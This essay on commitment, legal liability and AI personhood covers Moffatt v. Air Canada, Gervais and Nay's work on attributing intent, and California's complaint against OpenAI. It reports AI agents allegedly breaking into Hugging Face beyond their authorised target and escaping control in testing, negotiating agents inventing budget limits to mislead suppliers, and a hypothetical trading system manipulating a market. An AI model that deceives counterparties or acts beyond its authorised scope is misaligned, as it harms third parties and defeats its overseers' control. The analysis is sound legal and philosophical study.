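A mimic responds to a challenge with the sentences that usually follow one, while a scorekeeper works out how the challenge has changed the speakers' commitments. The two behave alike in familiar conversations, so useful tests have to distinguish them.

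- **Follow the consequences.** *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model denies what it has already committed itself to. A model that says Paris is the capital of France should not later deny that Paris is a city. The test is harder if the experimenter asks much later, in different words, and with a question that invites the wrong answer.
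- **Take away the evidence.** *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) looks for claims that are stronger than the speaker is entitled to make, because readers may build on an exaggerated claim for which nobody will ever hold the model to account. An experimenter could show a model five studies, let it state a conclusion, and then reveal that three of them were fraudulent. A scorekeeper should weaken its claim by about as much as the evidence has weakened.
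- **Press it with good and bad objections.** The experimenter gives a good reason in one conversation and only insists in another. A model that apologises equally readily in both has learned to apologise.
- **Keep two scores apart.** As Ben did when Anna bought her film ticket, a scorekeeper can say what another speaker would accept and what she is really committed to, and can update one without the other.
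- **Withdraw a claim that others have used.** An agent tells two colleagues that a file is safe and then finds that it isn't. A scorekeeper should correct the statement, withdraw what it concluded from it, and tell both colleagues.
- **Let somebody else break the rule.** The agent sees a teammate cheat and gains nothing by objecting. Later, the check rejects an honest program by mistake. A scorekeeper should object both times.
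- **Show it its own words.** The experimenter gives a new run a record of an earlier claim, once as its own and once as a stranger's. If the run has taken on the commitment, it should defend or retract the claim as its own, and merely assess the stranger's.

Once any of these tests became well known, developers could train a model to pass it. An experimenter can make that harder by running every test on an invented subject, such as a game with its own words, after explaining which claims about it rule out which others. No earlier text would contain the right replies, so a model that still tracked commitments correctly would be doing more than repeating how people usually talk.

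Passing would not satisfy Fenoglio, who thinks no behaviour can show that a system belongs among those who hold one another to account. If a system did pass, though, the engineer could correct it once and expect it to apply the correction throughout the rest of its work, instead of checking every later statement against the earlier ones herself.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that when a chatbot seems to tell someone something, treating it as speaking on another's behalf leaves a gap in responsibility towards that listener. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. If a model passed every test, it would be harder to deny that chatbots speak, but a listener who lost money by believing it would still not know whom to complain to, and would need someone able to pay her back.

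## An airline chatbot that promised a refund: who is bound by what a machine says

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt lost money by relying on what an Air Canada chatbot said. After a grandmother's death in Ontario, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could still apply for one but should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the deadline.

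Air Canada refused to pay because its policy excluded trips that were already over. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with this policy. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

### "A remarkable submission"

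Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers (2024), said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

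The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. None of this concerns what the chatbot believed or wanted, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

Rivers found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate. He awarded the difference of $650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The fares and charges he lists actually give a difference of $670.88, so slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

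The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. If the airline had taken reasonable care and the chatbot had still got the policy wrong, Moffatt would have lost that claim, whereas a promise binds even a careful person. Brandom's account doesn't need a promise here, because on his view anyone who makes a claim takes responsibility for it and entitles others to rely on it. The chatbot produced the words, the airline was responsible for them, and the award came to what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured them.

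Sambrotta doubted that a chatbot could be a spokesman, because it is usually hard to say whose claims it would be making. Here it is easy, since Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its fares. It would be harder if a general-purpose chatbot had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, because the airline would not have told him anything and the chatbot's developer would have had no fare to refund.

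The case is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal.

### Where the law needs intent

Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, but intent matters in other parts of the law. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that even there, courts have never simply reported what was in somebody's mind. Depending on what they need intent for, courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies that have no minds, and sometimes openly invent it.

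Contract law has to separate binding agreements from jokes and small talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in Virginia, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale anyway, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. His position was much like that of Brandom's drunken recruit. US statutes on electronic contracts extend the idea to programs. A company that sets up a program to make deals has to keep those deals, even if no human looked at them first.

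Gervais and Nay conclude from the law on human agents that a company is more responsible, rather than less, when its system acts more independently. Someone who tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms" has chosen to delegate the decision, and bears the risk of how the agent makes it. The company also usually knows more about its system than the people who deal with it.

Criminal law is harder, because punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Suppose a bank's trading system figures out on its own how to manipulate a market. Perhaps nobody at the bank intended this. Gervais and Nay see no point in convicting the system, because courts cannot meaningfully blame or punish it. They suggest asking whether the people who deployed it were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out how a system behaves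 may count as knowing.

This makes the intentional stance useful in court. Evidence that a system reliably pursues some goal helps to show what its owners could foresee, though it does not make the system guilty. Gervais and Nay report two experiments of this kind. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working server while the experimenters broke its tools, permissions and settings. It gave up in several trials but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. A company that knows this could foresee that its negotiating agent might lie to a supplier.

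The negotiation result is the more useful of the two. An agent with only one assigned task had little reason to change its goal, so its persistence is weak evidence of how a system with competing demands would behave.

Gervais and Nay also list five factors that should make courts readier to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how independently it acts
- how persistently it pursues a goal
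- how far its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Only independence and persistence tell us much about whether the system was trying to do anything. A system does not become more purposeful because nobody understands it, or because a hospital uses it. The other factors are good reasons to make somebody pay, and judges could cite them without mentioning intent. Gervais and Nay would reply that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Even so, a jury told that a system acted "intentionally" might well conclude that the system rather than its owner was to blame.

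### California sues the developer

California's suit against OpenAI tests these ideas in a much larger case than a dispute over a plane ticket. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change how it works and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

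In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and too little oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has since published reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

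Bonta writes that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and these claims are compatible. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open can foresee that someone may get hurt without being able to predict whom the tiger will attack. Bonta also makes the attack look foreseeable by describing the models in terms of goals, writing that they take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". If that description predicts what the agents do, it supports his case against the company whether or not the agents have minds.

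Unlike Moffatt's claim, California's suit faults the company for its own decisions, such as how it tested the models and what it told the public about its safeguards. Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer on its behalf. OpenAI's agents were authorised to attack only one server, and they did not break into Hugging Face on OpenAI's behalf. An employer is normally liable for what employees do within the scope of their work, so OpenAI could argue that its agents acted outside that scope. Suing over the company's own decisions largely avoids that argument.

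Responsibility can also extend beyond the company. In a separate complaint filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in the state.

### What a company wants and what it owes

Companies such as Air Canada and OpenAI are the most familiar example of something non-human that people can both predict as an agent and hold to commitments. One can predict an airline's prices by assuming that it wants full planes, and one can sue it for breaking a contract. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, observe that people interpret organisations and AI systems in much the same way, as single agents with beliefs and desires, because this is far easier than following all the parts. But the law gives duties to the organisations that provide and use AI systems, and none to the systems themselves.

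A company can have commitments that its staff do not share. A voting puzzle central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* shows why. Suppose three directors agree that the airline owes a refund if, and only if, its chatbot misinformed the customer and the customer relied on what it said.

| Director | Did the chatbot misinform the customer? | Did the customer rely on it? | Does the airline owe a refund? |
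|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board could reach a position it can defend by voting only on the conditions and accepting whatever follows. The airline would then be committed to a refund that two of its three directors think it doesn't owe.

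A company can also do what Brandom requires of a full participant. Air Canada can complain when a supplier delivers late, demand reasons and cancel the contract. Its employees do these things, but in the company's name and by its rules, and the complaint would still stand if they all resigned.

For Brandom, a status conferred entirely from outside would be enough for a chatbot to owe refunds, but not for it to have goals in his full sense. A newborn baby can inherit a house without understanding anything about property, because other people treat the house as hers, and a community could likewise decide to treat a chatbot as owing refunds. But original intentionality, in Brandom's account, depends on people holding one another to commitments, so the chatbot would also have to hold others to what they owed. Whether a language model can do that is the question about scorekeeping in the previous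 case, and a change in the law would not answer it.

A company run by an AI system separates the two issues. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company could sign contracts, chase late payments and be in debt, with a machine making every decision, but the debts would belong to the company. If the machine did all this well, it would be hard to deny that something was keeping score of who owed what, although the machine itself owed nothing and was owed nothing.

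### Two languages for software agents

In the 1990s, software engineers wanted programs from different companies to trade with one another. The programs needed a common language in which messages such as "inform", "request" or "promise" would mean the same thing to all of them, and the engineers had to choose whether to define those messages by intentions or by commitments. An industry group, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, proposed a standard that defined them by the sender's beliefs and intentions. A program could properly inform another of something only if the sender believed it and believed that the receiver did not.

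Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018) set out similar conditions for a request. The sender must want the thing done, believe the receiver can do it, and believe the receiver believes it can.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that nobody could check any of this. One company can't inspect another's program, he pointed out, and even complete knowledge of how a program works does not settle what it believes. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the person meant by it, and clicking "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge.

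Singh wrote a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, context, content)

The debtor makes the commitment, the creditor is the one to whom it is made, and the context is the group whose rules apply. Suppose a seller's program offers a buyer's program 40 chairs for $2,000, to arrive by Friday. The offer creates

C(seller, buyer, market, if the buyer accepts, 40 chairs arrive by Friday)

Here is the whole exchange in both systems.

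| Event | Beliefs and intentions | Public commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The seller offers the chairs | The seller must intend to deliver if the buyer accepts, and believe that the buyer does not know this yet | The seller is committed to delivering if the buyer accepts |
| The buyer accepts | The buyer must want the chairs and believe that the seller can deliver them | The seller is committed to delivering by Friday, and the buyer to paying $2,000 on delivery |
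| The seller delivers and reports it | The seller must believe that the chairs have arrived | Delivery fulfils the seller's commitment, and the report commits it to the chairs' having arrived |
| Alternatively, Friday passes without any chairs | The seller has broken no rule if it meant to deliver when it made the offer | The seller is in breach, whatever it meant |

The last row shows the practical advantage of Singh's system. Anyone who has the messages and can see the loading dock can tell that the seller is in breach. In the other system, the buyer would have to prove that the seller never meant to deliver, and a seller that changed its mind on Thursday would have done nothing wrong. The date matters too, because Singh's basic formula for a promise states only that something will happen eventually, and a seller who promises chairs without a date can always claim that they are still on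 the way.

Borrowing from Habermas, Singh held that a speaker claims to be right, sincere and justified in speaking, and he treated each claim as a commitment. When the seller promises the chairs, it makes two commitments to the buyer, that the chairs will arrive and that it intends to send them. It makes a third to the market as a whole, that it can do what it promises. The buyer may never find out whether the seller was sincere, but can complain if the seller contradicts itself. Breaking a commitment can create another, such as a duty to refund the buyer.

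The buyer cannot learn from the system which seller to trust, so she has to make a prediction, and attributing beliefs and intentions to the sellers may be the best way to do it. Singh accepted that beliefs and intentions could be useful for designing a program, but not that they could be the sole basis for what its messages mean to others.

Today's language-model agents have also made it harder to tell what kind of message has been sent. Singh could assume that every message carried a label such as "promise", but agents that negotiate in ordinary English don't attach labels. "Kindly do so within 90 days" could be a promise, a description of company policy or a piece of advice. Someone has to decide what a reasonable customer would have taken it to mean, as the Virginia court did with the farm.

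In Singh's definitions, the program that sends a message is usually also the debtor. This works as long as each program represents an owner who will pay. Without such an owner, a buyer can prove that a program is in breach and still not get her money back.

### Should an AI system have a status of its own?

Some people would solve this by making AI systems legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) cites a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI systems economic rights like those of companies. A system with its own money could pay for the harm it caused, even if no human had been careless. It would also have something to lose by breaking an agreement, which might give it a reason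 to keep one.

Gervais and Nay think personhood is unnecessary, because the law can already attribute a system's conduct to the people and companies behind it. They compare AI systems to animals. If a dog has a history of biting and attacks someone, courts make its owner pay without deciding what the dog intended. Gervais and Nay also worry that personhood would let the companies behind AI systems escape blame. If the chatbot had been a separate person with no money, Moffatt might have won $650.88 from a defendant that could not pay. A legislature could require every AI person to carry insurance, but the airline would presumably pay the premiums, and holding the airline liable from the start would be simpler.

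Their objection that personhood brings rights and moral standing along with duties is weaker. Legislators can grant some of these without the others, as they do with companies, which can own property but cannot vote. Gervais and Nay themselves discuss Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger's view that legal personhood is just a bundle of legal norms. On that view, the useful question is which norms, if any, should apply to an AI system.

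Ward asks what would make an AI system a person in the philosophical sense, and proposes three necessary conditions:

- **Agency.** Describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue coherent goals in many different environments.
- **Theory of mind.** It has beliefs about what others believe and want, and can use them to communicate in language.
- **Self-awareness.** It knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can step back from its own goals and change them.

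Ward found the evidence about existing models inconclusive and knew of no test for whether a model could reflect on its goals and revise them. Much of that evidence came from GPT-4-generation models, so it is a poor guide to current systems.

The agency condition is close to Dennett's account, which Ward draws on. The theory of mind condition looks like Brandom's requirement that participants treat one another as participants, but it is weaker. A poker player needs a good idea of what her opponent believes, but she doesn't need to hold him to any commitment. A system could likewise meet Ward's condition by predicting people very well and still be unable to tell a broken promise from a surprising event. The ability to revise one's own goals is closer to what Haugeland wanted, though Ward does not require the system to care whether it gets things right.

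Ward leaves open which entity would be the person if a model met all three conditions. It might be the model, each copy of it, or a copy that has had a little further training. Gervais and Nay raise a similar problem when they object that AI systems can turn into "different" persons. A creditor needs the debtor to still exist when the debt is due. Registration could partly solve this problem. An official register identifies each company even after all its staff and shareholders have changed, and a government could register AI systems too, with a rule that a retrained model keeps its predecessor's debts. Creditors would then know whom to sue, but the rule wouldn't settle whether the retrained model was the same thinker.

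A shell company with no employees is therefore a legal person even though it meets none of Ward's conditions for personhood, and an AI system that met all of them might still have no legal standing anywhere. If the aim is to make sure that customers get their money back, legislators can give legal status to a system that understands nothing, and should ask only whether this works better than suing the owner. The system's abilities matter a great deal if the aim is to protect the system itself. Ward warns that a system able to reflect on its goals might reject them because people had imposed them by force, and that controlling it in this way might be wrong if it were a person.
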